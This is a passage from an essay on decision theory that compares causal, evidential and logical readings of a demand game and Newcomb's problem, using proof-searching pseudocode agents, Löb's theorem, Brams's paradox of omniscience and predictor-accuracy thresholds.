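Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that the logical reading gives the right meaning to "if A were to write 9". He argues that if a box in front of you is empty and you can't change its contents, you would get an empty box if you took it, even if a predictor had emptied it after forecasting your choice. Similarly, if B's paper has a 5 on it, it is natural to say that A would get nothing if A were to write 9. He accepts that when a predictor is highly reliable, a "backtracking" reading, on which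 the past would have been different too, can become available alongside the more ordinary one.

He also objects that A has to suppose something impossible. If A's procedure produces a 5, the supposition that it produces a 9 is mathematically false, and A could use it to prove anything about B's reply, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of the program that always outputs Low. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz wonders why they don't have the agent suppose something false but possible, such as that it is the kind of agent who writes 9. That would avoid the impossibility, but A would still need a reason to base its choice on how a different kind of agent would have fared.

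The causal reading also has a problem, which *Pragmatic FDT* illustrates with a predictor that makes a prediction before the agent's choice, runs an identical prediction afterwards, and then looks at the choice. According to the post, a causal reasoner cannot model all three as agreeing. This seems too strong for the demand game, since an A who expects to write 5 can fully expect B to have foreseen it. The problem arises when A assesses numbers it doesn't expect to write, because A then imagines B being wrong. The post cites Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) for a case in which this leads a causal reasoner to voluntarily accept a bet that loses money on average.

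### McClennen and Gibbard on moving first

Gibbard wrote his paper in reply to the philosopher Edward McClennen, whose *The theory of rationality for ideal games* (1992) had used an argument very like A's against game theory itself. The argument concerns an idealised game, also described in McClennen's *Rational choice in the context of ideal games* (2011), in which the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality, options and preferences. Game theorists usually take this to imply that any conclusive reason one player has for a choice is also accessible to the other.

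Gibbard calls the disputed premise the Mutual Predictability Assumption. It holds that, throughout your reasoning, you are convinced that your opponent has foreseen whatever you will conclude is rational and expects you to do it. By Gibbard's account, McClennen argued that this would justify the ridiculous rule of judging each strategy by how things would go if your opponent had correctly foreseen it. Someone who follows this rule acts as if the opponent will see their move before responding, when in fact the opponent will not. If both drivers in a game of Chicken follow it, they crash. McClennen concluded that the assumption was untenable.

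Gibbard agreed that the rule was ridiculous but denied that it followed from the assumption. He distinguished two tests that a strategy might have to pass. In the standard test, we work out the opponent's best reply to the strategy and then check that no alternative would do better against *that same reply*. In the test he calls silly, the opponent makes a new best reply to each alternative. In the demand game, the standard test compares entries within a row of the table, and every number from 0 to 9 passes. The silly test compares entries along the diagonal, and of those ten numbers only 9 passes. A's argument for writing 9 therefore relies on the test that both philosophers rejected.

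Gibbard thinks the assumption supports only the epistemic conditional. The opponent he describes predicts your choice by working out what is rational for you to do. If the rational choice is 5, the opponent expects 5, which is accurate for rational players. But if you were to write 9 anyway, the opponent would still expect 5 and would be wrong.

If nine different numbers are all rational for A, the B of the demand game can't predict which one A will write just from knowing the correct theory of rationality and that A is rational. Gibbard himself asks, near the end of his paper, why the correct theory shouldn't endorse several choices as equally rational. To predict A's number reliably, B must therefore know something about A in particular, as the program in Soares and Fallenstein's story does by simulating the human. A can then truly claim that if it had been going to write 9, B would have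 known.

That claim lets A answer Gibbard's point about an opponent who would have been wrong. It doesn't settle whether A has a reason to demand more, because a causal theorist can accept it and still ask what would happen if A wrote 9 given what B has already written. The causal and logical readings differ mainly over whether A may let B's number vary in answering that question.

A formal model can also leave the choice of test open. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define agents relative to a "rationality relation", which specifies the policies an agent might adopt in each context. They mainly use the best-reply relation, but suggest that others may matter for artificial agents that meet copies of themselves or can access each other's parameters.

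### An onlooker who has seen B's number

A friendly onlooker who had seen a 5 on B's paper should advise A to write 5, because writing 9 would leave A with nothing. This advice is the same however well B predicts.

If the onlooker had seen a 1, the right advice would have been to write 9. So although A knows that a good adviser would recommend 10 minus B's number, A doesn't know what number that is. In Newcomb's problem, an onlooker who has looked inside the opaque box will always recommend taking both boxes, so the chooser already knows the advice. A blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, bases the argument for taking both boxes on the general principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. A knows of no such alternative if A expects to write 5, and so expects a 5 from B, or if A expects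 to write 9.

The case of the 5 seems to count against the diagonal comparison, because the onlooker can see that acting on it would cost A $5. A defender of writing 9 can reply that if B is a perfect predictor, B wrote 5 because A was going to write 5, so A will do what the onlooker recommends without hearing it. If A had been going to write 9, the onlooker would have seen a 1 and recommended 9. So if B is perfect, A never writes 9 when the onlooker would recommend 5.

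I think this reply shows that people who write 9 do well, but it gives no reason to change a 5 to a 9 once B has answered the 5. The deduction is a good reason to have been someone who writes 9 all along, but it is an open question whether A can still act on that reason during the game.

The situation changes if A learns B's number from the onlooker before writing its own. Suppose A would then make its best reply, and B foresees this. B can write 9, knowing that A will hear of it and settle for 1. B gets the larger share because A would adjust its demand to the report. If A would instead write 9 whatever the onlooker reported, it would get $9 from a perfect predictor.

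Schwarz considers such policies insane when they require someone to ignore obvious facts about their situation. If someone is blackmailing you, he argues, you can pay or refuse, but you can no longer choose not to have a blackmailer. Similarly, an A who hears that B has written 5 is choosing between $5 and nothing. Schwarz assumes that the predictor is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an A who always writes 9 would lose $5 in the rare cases where B has written 5, but get $9 in the others.

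### Prediction and commitment

If A could visibly bind itself to write 9 before B chose, B would write 1, just as if A had shown B the paper. The economist Thomas Schelling is known for his work on such commitments, in which a player gains by visibly giving up some of its options. All three readings support making the commitment if A can, because it causes B to write 1.

In the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one commenter argued that A's predictability gives it the same advantage, because B can foresee that A will defect and no longer has to consider that A might cooperate. Another commenter objected that the human in the story had made no binding commitment, only a move in a game. Someone defending the first position replied that the human had done something "functionally equivalent", because working out one's best strategy against a perfect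 predictor narrows the options the predictor thinks one might take, just as a commitment does. The defender accepted that this equivalence wouldn't suit every context, but thought the effect on this game was the same.

The equivalence holds for B, who has the same reason to write 1 whether A has bound itself to 9 or is just going to write it. It is less convincing for A, because a commitment is a separate, earlier act that A can judge by its effect on B. A commitment also removes the option of writing 5, whereas an A who is only predictable still has that option and is using the deduction to decide whether to take it. The comparison explains why writing 9 succeeds if A was going to write it, but A still needs a reason to write 9.

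Yudkowsky and Soares use commitment to argue that prediction differs from mere correlation. A causal reasoner would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, but would refuse one not to smoke in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. They claim that an agent who follows their theory needs no commitments in Newcomb's problem, because it can adopt the best disposition on the spot. A causal theorist would answer that B has already made its prediction by the time the agent chooses.

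The timing matters in the same way for anyone who teaches or designs A. Sjölander proposes to judge decision theories by imagining that someone enforces each one across a population, for instance through education. Suppose a teacher persuades the 1,000 players in the earlier example to write 9. They get $9 each if the lessons come before B reads their inclinations, but average 9 cents if the lessons come afterwards. Schwarz likewise distinguishes what an engineer should build from what an agent should do once it faces the choice. A causal theorist designing A in advance could build it to write 9 without giving up any of the theory.

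Another commenter on Gram_Stone's post observed that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken, but that making yourself stupider to gain this advantage raises the same difficulties as any other attempt to commit yourself. Someone replied that the rock's advantage is having nothing to lose. But A has something to lose. If B has predicted a 5, switching to 9 costs A the $5 it was about to receive.

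## Reasoning about a program and running it

A rock with "9" written on it makes the same demand of everybody, whereas an A who deduces B's reply demands 9 only where the deduction works. The difference is easy to see if both players are short computer programs that can read each other's code:

```
function B():
    m = A()
    return 10 - m

function A():
    for each m from 0 to 9:
        search all proofs up to a fixed length for a proof that
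        "if A() returns m, then B() returns 10 - m"
    if the search succeeded for every m, return 9
    otherwise return 1
```

B's first line runs A from start to finish and stores the number that comes out. Its second line returns whatever is left of the 10. A never runs B, and works only from the text of the two programs. (A program can contain its own text by a standard trick, quining.)

The ten proofs are short and alike. If A() returns 7, B's first line stores 7 and its second line returns 10 − 7, which is 3. This proof uses B's two lines and no facts about how A works. A finds all ten proofs and returns 9. When B runs A, it gets 9 and returns 1.

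If we replace B with a program that always returns 5, A can no longer find all ten proofs. A then returns 1 and gets $1, while the replacement program gets nothing.

An A that had read B's code could ask for 10, because this B would then return 0. The A above asks for only 9 to match the original puzzle.

### What happens if A runs B

A player who wants to know what B will write might try the more obvious method:

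```
function A():
    n = B()
    return 10 - n
```

B's first line runs A, and A's first line runs B. Each call waits for the next one to finish, so neither program ever returns a number. A faster computer would only add unfinished calls more quickly.

A time limit stops the loop but doesn't make the method work. Suppose A runs B for a thousand steps and returns 5 if B has not finished by then. When B runs this A, the A inside it starts another B, stops it after a thousand steps and returns 5, so B returns 5. The real A also stops B after a thousand steps and returns 5. Both programs now halt, but running B has given A no information. A gets $5 because its programmer chose 5 as the fallback, and with 9 as the fallback it would have got $9.

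### One value or a whole rule

A can run B safely if B no longer needs to run A. Suppose B made its prediction yesterday and left behind a program that just prints B's number. A runs the program and sees a 1, so it knows what B wrote, but not what B would have written if A had been going to write 5. A would be in the same position if the friendly onlooker had told it B's number.

The proofs instead give A a response function that covers every number from 0 to 9, including the nine that A will not write.

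A could try to build the same table by running B ten times, each time replacing A with a dummy program that returns a fixed number. B would return 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. This works for the two-line B only because its output depends on nothing but the number its opponent returns. Suppose B first read its opponent's code and returned 10 if it found the word "proof" there. B would respond to the dummies as before, but it would return 10 against A, whose code contains that word, and A would get nothing.

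Some programs treat two opponents differently even when the opponents behave identically. One simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a copy whose code contains an extra, irrelevant comment. Before A can use the dummies as stand-ins for itself, it must establish that B uses only its opponent's output. No number of test runs can prove this, but it is obvious from B's two lines of code.

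### Whether A is a perfect predictor too

In the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gram_Stone tried to distinguish A's predictive ability from B's by calling A "zonkerly predictive" and B "pleglishly predictive". An objector asked why the distinction mattered if both players' predictions were always accurate. Slepnev replied that his 2011 post had made the distinction mathematically precise, and that the two agents provably behave differently.

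The distinction matters when A and B face other opponents, though it makes no difference to who is right in a single game between them. Let C be a program that returns the billionth decimal digit of pi. B can play against C by running it and asking for the rest of the $10. A's search for ten proofs fails because C's number doesn't depend on A's, so A falls back on 1. B's method works against any opponent that eventually returns a number, as long as B has time to run it, while A's deduction works only if the opponent's reply depends on A's number in a way that A can prove.

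The objector also suggested that A has something like free will while B can only react, and that the player who only reacts naturally loses. This is partly right, because in the code B's number is a function of A's number, and A's number is not calculated from B's. But A is as deterministic as B, so the asymmetry doesn't require A to be any freer than B.

### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

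Two theorems in the theory of computation show that no general method can work out every opponent's response function from its code.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H's answer is that D halts, and halts if H's answer is that D never halts. H would therefore be wrong about D.

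Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and that some programs have and others lack. According to Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Replying with 10 − m to every opponent that returns a number m from 0 to 9 is one such property, so A cannot have a test that correctly decides, for every opponent, whether it is safe to write 9.

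Both theorems concern methods that must give the right answer about *every* program. Neither prevents A from proving something about one particular program, as it does with the two-line B. They also allow methods that answer correctly about many programs and give up on the rest. The A at the start is one of these methods, because its search always ends, and it returns 1 if it hasn't found all the proofs.

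However, A will fail to recognise some opponents who would have given way. Suppose B first checks every even number from 4 up to some enormous limit, and returns 10 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Otherwise it returns 10 − m as before. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, there is no such even number, and this B behaves exactly like the two-line B. But nobody has proved the conjecture, and A's search is unlikely to find a proof.

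Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that searches for proofs of any length. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each it checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that some policy leads to it. If there is no proof, an ordinary program would search forever and never reach the next outcome. The procedure therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts. Soares and Fallenstein think this forgivable because they intend the procedure to define the best policy rather than to be software.

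Limiting the length of the proofs makes the search finite, but it can still be too slow. Suppose B runs A for at most N steps, where N is a large number with no pattern. Any proof about B has to include B's code, which contains N. Writing N takes about log₂ N binary digits, and there are about N strings of that length. If A tries every string in turn, it will still be searching when B stops running it, and B will have no prediction to respond to, so A needs a faster way to find its proof.

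Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. Any program can check, for example, whether its opponent's code contains a certain phrase. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants looked for a string that stood for a promise to cooperate, and defected if it was missing. Filan says this doesn't quite make sense on reflection, and a program could obviously contain the string and defect anyway. He still thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent's code. In the demand game, A would need more than this, because finding a phrase in B's code proves nothing about how B will reply to a 9.

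### Agent simulates predictor

In Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. As Drescher originally described it, the predictor reasons abstractly from a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than simulating the agent in detail.

Once the agent has run the simulation, it assigns a probability of 1 to one of the two predictions, and conditioning on anything else doesn't change that probability. The agent therefore treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes, as the predictor foresees. Drescher pointed out that the agent would be better off with a different decision theory, from which the predictor could deduce that the agent would take one box.

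The story is consistent and the predictor is right, but some readers thought the problem contradicted itself because we treat the prediction as depending on the agent's decision when we work out what is in the box, and as fixed when we work out the decision. The agent holds the prediction fixed when it evaluates its options, as causal decision theorists do, but here it does so because it has computed the prediction.

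Slepnev's 2011 model replaces both the high-level understanding and the simulation with searches for proofs. The agent generates every proof up to some length M, and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor generates proofs only up to a much smaller length N, and if it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills or empties the box accordingly. But the predictor's proof system has an extra axiom, that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor can then argue as follows:

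1. The agent has enough time to trace the predictor's whole run, so it will prove that the opaque box contains X dollars, whatever X turns out to be.
2. It will therefore prove that taking one box pays X and that taking both pays X + 1,000.
3. Suppose the agent takes one box anyway. It must have found another proof, that taking one box pays at least X + 1,000. Combined with the proof that one box pays X, this proves that the agent does not take one box.
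4. But the agent's system can also prove, by tracing the agent's run, that the agent does take one box. The system would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the extra axiom.
5. So the agent takes both boxes.

The argument is short enough for the predictor to find, and the predictor leaves the box empty. The predictor can reach step 5 without knowing X, so before deciding, it can predict how the agent will respond to its decision.

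The agent could not fairly have a matching axiom about the predictor's system. If each system proved the other consistent, each would also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both would be inconsistent.

### The lemma about ZFC and PA

The post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two cases that differ in who has which proof system. The systems are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true.

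Both cases depend on a lemma. Let P be a program that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a proof of length about log N that P finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about log N of the statement "P returns 1 if and only if PA proves that P returns 1."

If PA proves that P returns 1, then P does return 1, and ZFC can prove this because it proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if P returns 1, then PA can prove it with a proof that lists every step of P's run. This proof is finite because the run has at most N steps.

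The PA proof may be very long, because it has to record the state of the program at each step. The ZFC proof only has to show that such a PA proof exists. It can refer to the number N without going through N steps, and writing N takes only about log N digits. A player that reasons in ZFC can therefore draw conclusions about a computation it has no time to run.

### The agent takes one box

In the case that goes well, the agent uses ZFC and the predictor, Omega, uses PA. Omega searches proofs in PA until it finds a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. Omega fills the opaque box if it proved that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

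The agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and finally $0. As soon as it finds such a proof, it takes that action. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

For a large enough N, the agent takes one box and Omega fills it:

1. The agent's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. Since Omega is looking for that very PA proof, the agent can prove that if it takes one box, it gets $1,000,000.
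2. The agent looks for $1,001,000 first. If it found a proof that taking both boxes pays this much, it would take both at once. Omega would then prove that it takes both and leave the opaque box empty, so the agent would get only $1,000. ZFC could prove that as well and would be inconsistent. If we assume that ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof.
3. A proof that taking one box pays $1,001,000 would lead to a contradiction in the same way, because the agent would take one box and get $1,000,000. So would a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,000,000.
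4. The agent therefore acts on the proof from step 1 and takes one box. Its run is finite, so PA proves what it did. Omega finds that proof and fills the box.

Omega may have to search a vast number of PA proofs before it finds the right one. The agent doesn't have to repeat that search to know how it would turn out if the agent took one box.

The same construction works in the demand game. Let B search for a proof in PA of which number A writes, then write 10 minus that number. If A does a limited search for proofs in ZFC, it can prove that if it writes 9, then PA proves that it writes 9, and so B writes 1. A can prove this even though it could never run B's search to the end.

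### The agent takes both boxes

Now exchange the proof systems. Omega searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all the proofs in PA, going through the payoffs in the same order as before. The agent has the greater computing power this time, and it does worse:

1. Omega's search is limited, so the lemma applies to Omega. ZFC has a short proof that Omega fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does, and the same goes for leaving it empty.
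2. Suppose Omega fills the box. PA then proves that the box is full, so the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. It finds no proof that taking one box pays as much. If it did, it would take one box and get $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false.
3. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. PA then proves that it is empty, so the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,000. It finds no proof that taking one box pays $1,000 or more, because it would then take one box and get nothing.
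4. The agent takes both boxes in either event. All of this has a short proof in ZFC, so Omega finds it and leaves the opaque box empty.

Taken literally, the agent in step 3 could never finish, because it would have to reject infinitely many PA proofs before moving on from $1,001,000. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* avoids this problem by giving both the agent and Omega oracles. In its version of the one-box case, the agent has a halting oracle for ZFC, and Omega has a more powerful oracle for PA extended with more true statements. The proofs then work as before and give the same two results.

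### Less computing power, stronger axioms

In both cases, the side with less computing power proves how the other side will respond. The table lists these cases next to the demand game.

| Game | Proves the other's response | Does the longer computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, agent uses ZFC | Agent | Omega | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, Omega uses ZFC | Omega | Agent | Both boxes, $1,000 |
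| Demand game | A | B | A gets $9, B gets $1 |

In the top row, Omega has more computing power but loses nothing by it, because it has no money at stake. In the other two rows, the player with more computing power is playing for money and does worse than it might have.

In the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gram_Stone suggested a different version of the demand game, in which both players are treated as formal systems and B is the stronger one. B can then prove whatever A proves about A's choice, so A can force B to prove that A defects, which explains how B foresees the defection. But A also has to prove that B will respond to the defection correctly, and A can't prove that a stronger system is consistent. The two-line B avoids this difficulty because it predicts A by running A and doesn't rely on any axioms that A would have to trust.

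The agent that takes both boxes does face the difficulty, because it reasons in PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. Slepnev's agent also lacks a proof that the predictor's system is consistent. Arguably, both agents are right to take both boxes. In terms of the demand game, they have not established premise 1, that the other player will have predicted whatever they do, and without it they have little reason to give up $1,000.

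The agent's inability to trust Omega only partly excuses it. The agent can prove that taking one box pays $0, and it finds no proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000. If trust were the only problem, we might expect it to find no proof of either payoff. The $0 is correct in that the opaque box really is empty, but the box is empty because Omega foresaw that the agent would take both.

### Spurious proofs

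The A at the start of the pseudocode can return only 9 or 1, and anyone who reads its last two lines can prove that it never returns 5. Any conditional about the option not taken is then provable, as it was for the program that always outputs Low. "If A() returns 5, B() returns 5" has a valid proof, but so do "if A() returns 5, B() returns 10" and "if A() returns 5, B() returns 0".

Decision theorists call such proofs spurious when an agent might mistake them for information about its options. The original A is safe from them because it only looks for ten particular conditionals, all of which follow from B's code anyway. A version of A with a more open-ended search might have trouble. Suppose it looks for any proof of the form "if A() returns 5, A gets so many dollars" and acts on the first one it finds. If it finds a proof that A gets nothing for returning 5, it may reject 5. The conditional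 is then true because A never returns 5, so no contradiction arises.

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an agent that reads the code of a program representing the world. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent's code both to fill the opaque box and to calculate the payoff. The agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, that if it returns a certain action, the world program returns a certain payoff.

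An agent can protect itself from spurious proofs that make a policy look better than it is by looking for the best outcome first and acting immediately. Soares and Fallenstein explain why their version of UDT picks the best policy with a provable outcome when it reasons about itself, even though it can go wrong about a program that always outputs Low. Suppose it could prove that it will not choose some policy. It could then prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a contradiction, and it would immediately choose that policy. It would have proved something false, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. They credit this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014). Steps 2 and 3 of the one-box case rely on the same idea.

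The protection disappears if the agent acts on any valid proof that an action is best. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how a badly chosen proof can lead such an agent to take the worse of two actions. The example depends on Löb's theorem, which states that if a system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X.

The same trick would work in the demand game. Let X be the statement that if A writes 1, A gets $1, and if A writes anything else, A gets at most $1. Suppose a search procedure looks for a proof of X and gives A any proof it finds, and that A writes 1 if it receives one.

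1. If X is provable, the search procedure finds the proof and A writes 1.
2. B then writes 9, so A gets $1, and the first half of X is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because A does not write anything else.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. The system can prove this by following steps 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. The search procedure finds the proof, and A writes 1.

A could have had $9, and every step of the reasoning that cost it $8 was valid. The search procedure here was designed to find a harmful proof, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* argues that a search could also find one by accident. If the world program does a long calculation before it pays out for the better action, the proof that this action is better becomes longer. The spurious proof in favour of the other action stays about the same length, so a search that starts with short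 proofs may find it first.

One way to prevent this is to make the agent contradict unfavourable proofs about itself. In *a model of udt without proof limits*, an agent that proves it will not take an action takes that action. This can also disrupt other players' attempts to predict the agent. Suppose the agent finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0, and keeps searching until it finds the genuine proof that action 2 yields 10. Together, the proofs show that it does not take action 2, so it takes action 2, and its proof system has proved something false. If the system is sound, the agent can't have found the spurious proof. The argument relies on the genuine proof not being too much longer than the spurious one. According to the post, this should hold in its simple example because any proof about the world program must include at least that program's code.

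The ten proofs in the original pseudocode don't need any of these safeguards. Each uses only the two lines of B, so it would still work, word for word, if we replaced A's code with any other program's. A spurious proof that writing 5 yields nothing would fail if we replaced A with a program that returns 5.

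## Which games reward the predicted player, and how accurate the predictor must be

If A acts on its deduction, it chooses the number that pays it most given B's best reply. The firm that moves first in Stackelberg competition, called the leader, solves the same problem. A therefore gets the leader's payoff, $9 in the demand game, although B never sees A's number.

If B has a unique best reply to each of A's choices, A does at least as well by leading as in any equilibrium where neither player randomises. In such an equilibrium B already makes its best reply to A's choice, so A can lead with that choice and get the same payoff. But A may gain nothing by leading, and in some games A would do better by randomising against a B who can't predict.

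The table below compares four games, listing A's payoff first. In Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and A wins a dollar from B if the sides match and loses a dollar to B if they differ. In the coordination game, two friends choose between two cafés, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't.

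| Game | Equilibria without prediction | A knows that B predicts perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4, 2 or 2, 4, or an average of 2.5 each | 4, 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Matching pennies | An average of 0 each | −1, 1 |
| Coordination | 1, 1, or an average of 0.5 each | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, A expects 4 from driving straight and 2 from swerving, because B will foresee the swerve and drive straight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B defects whatever it foresees, so A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, as it would against any opponent.

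In matching pennies, B foresees A's side and shows the other one, so A always loses. Against an ordinary opponent, A could break even on average by tossing the coin. This still works if B can predict only that A will toss it, but it fails if B can also predict how it will land. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who commits to a set of probabilities and keeps the draw hidden does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game.

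Prediction helps both friends in the coordination game, because B goes wherever A is going and they always meet. If they preferred different cafés, they would meet at A's favourite.

### Brams's paradox of omniscience

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter first published in 1983, Steven Brams counted the games in which foresight backfires as it does in Chicken. An ordinary person (role A) plays against an omniscient "superior being" (role B). Each has two options and ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), without ties. There are 78 games with this structure if we treat games that differ only in how the options or players are labeled as the same.

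In six of the 78 games, including Chicken, B's omniscience gives A its best outcome and B a lower-ranked one. Brams excludes games in which either player has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other player does) that would have led to that outcome anyway, because A wouldn't need B's omniscience there. Each of the six games has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one best for A and the other best for B. The predicted player chooses between them, so B would get its best outcome if the players swapped roles.

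In two more games, A can hold B to an outcome that B ranks lower than A does, although it is only A's second best. One game that fits Brams's description has these rankings, A's first:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays top** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A plays bottom** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |

If A plays top, B foresees it and plays right, which leaves A with 1. If A plays bottom, B plays left and A gets 3. So A plays bottom and B gets 2. Both would prefer top and left, but they can't reach that outcome because B would take advantage of A's playing top by playing right.

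A must also know that B is omniscient, which Brams makes a condition of the paradox. In the two cases below, B gains from predicting well but does worse when A knows about it. Suppose A doesn't know B can predict and tosses a coin to decide whether to swerve. B foresees the result and gets 4 when A swerves and 2 when A stands firm, an average of 3. Once A knows what B can do, A always stands firm and B always gets 2. Similarly, in the demand game, if A would write 5 against a stranger, B gets $5, but B gets only $1 once A learns how well B predicts.

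Brams proposes a way out for B, which is to let the players keep moving after their first choices. In Chicken, suppose both drivers have swerved, so each has 3, and A considers standing firm instead:

1. A stands firm, and the payoffs become 4 for A and 2 for B.
2. B stands firm too, and both get 1.
3. A would rather have 2 than 1, so A swerves. B now has 4.
4. B has its best outcome and stays there.

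A can see that standing firm would end with a payoff of 2, so A keeps the 3. B reasons the same way, so both keep swerving. Brams calls this kind of outcome a nonmyopic equilibrium. If A stands firm at the start, an omniscient B is no longer stuck with 2, because B can carry out steps 2 to 4.

This resolution answers the paradox by changing the rules. It suits a drawn-out dispute in which both sides can back down better than it suits two cars, and it doesn't help in the demand game, where the players write their numbers once. It also fails in some games that do allow further moves. The second edition of the book containing the chapter, *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007), follows the resolution with a second paradox of omniscience, which further moves may not resolve.

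### How often B must be right

Few real predictors are perfect, so suppose B is right with probability p whichever option A chooses, and makes its best reply to its prediction. A is deciding between a bold option, which pays well if B foresees it, and a more cautious one. Let G be how much more the bold option pays than the cautious one if B is right, and L how much less it pays if B is wrong. The bold option is better on average when pG > (1 − p)L, that is, when p > L/(L + G).

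In the game with numbers from 0 to 3, A gets $2 for writing 2 if B predicts it and nothing if B expects a 1. A gets $1 for writing 1 in either case. G and L are therefore both 1, so writing 2 is better if p is greater than 1/2. Gram_Stone reached the same threshold in the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* by comparing 2p with 1.

In the full demand game, we also have to specify what B expects when it is wrong. If it then expects A to write 5, A gets $9 with probability p by writing 9 and a certain $5 by writing 5, so writing 9 is better if p is greater than 5/9. The same fraction came up under the causal reading, where A had to assign that probability to its own writing of 9. It recurs because in both cases A is comparing a certain $5 with a chance that B has written 1.

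The table below applies the formula to these games, to two versions of Chicken, and to Newcomb's problem.

| Bold option and alternative | Bold option pays (B right / B wrong) | Alternative pays (B right / B wrong) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-to-3 game: write 2, or write 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1/2 |
| Demand game: write 9, or write 5 | 9 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 5/9 |
| Chicken, crash worth 1: stand firm, or swerve | 4 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 1/2 |
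| Chicken, crash worth −10: stand firm, or swerve | 4 / −10 | 2 / 3 | 13/15 |
| Newcomb's problem: take one box, or take both | 1,000,000 / 0 | 1,000 / 1,001,000 | 0.5005 |

The two versions of Chicken rank the outcomes in the same order, so Brams classifies them as the same game. But making the crash worse raises the accuracy A needs from B from 50 per cent to about 87 per cent. If a crash were worth −1,000, B would have to be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time. A predictor accurate enough to justify asking for $9 may therefore not be accurate enough to justify refusing to swerve in Chicken.

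These thresholds apply if A accepts the evidential reading, or if A accepts the logical reading and B's accuracy comes from modelling A's decision. They don't apply on the causal reading.

### Which mistakes matter

So far p has been the same for both options, but a predictor with high overall accuracy can still be wrong about everyone who makes the bolder choice, like the B that always predicts 5. A predictor with low overall accuracy can also be reliable enough to make the bolder choice worthwhile. In the 0-to-3 game, only B's accuracy about people who write 2 matters, because an A who writes 1 gets $1 anyway. If 90 people in 100 wrote 1 and the other 10 wrote 2, a B that was wrong about the 90 and right about the 10 would have an overall accuracy of 10 per cent, but writing 2 would earn $2 every time.

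The direction of an error matters as much in the full game. Suppose A writes 7. If B overestimates A's demand and expects 8, B writes 2, so A still gets $7 and B misses out on the unclaimed dollar. If B underestimates it and expects 6, B writes 4, the sum is 11, and neither player gets anything.

The threshold of 5/9 also depends on a mistaken B expecting a 5. If a mistaken B expects an 8 instead, B writes 2, so A can be sure of $8 by writing 8, and writing 9 is better only if p is greater than 8/9. If a mistaken B expects a 2, A can be sure of only $2, and writing 9 is better if p is greater than 2/9. So against a B that is right 60 per cent of the time, A should write 9 if B's mistaken guesses are 5s, but 8 if they are 8s.

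Both kinds of mistake affect A in Chicken, but unequally. If B wrongly expects A to stand firm, B swerves, and an A who also swerves gets 3 instead of 2. If B wrongly expects A to swerve, they crash. Suppose the crash is worth −10, and compare two predictors that are each right about 90 per cent of drivers on average, when half the drivers swerve:

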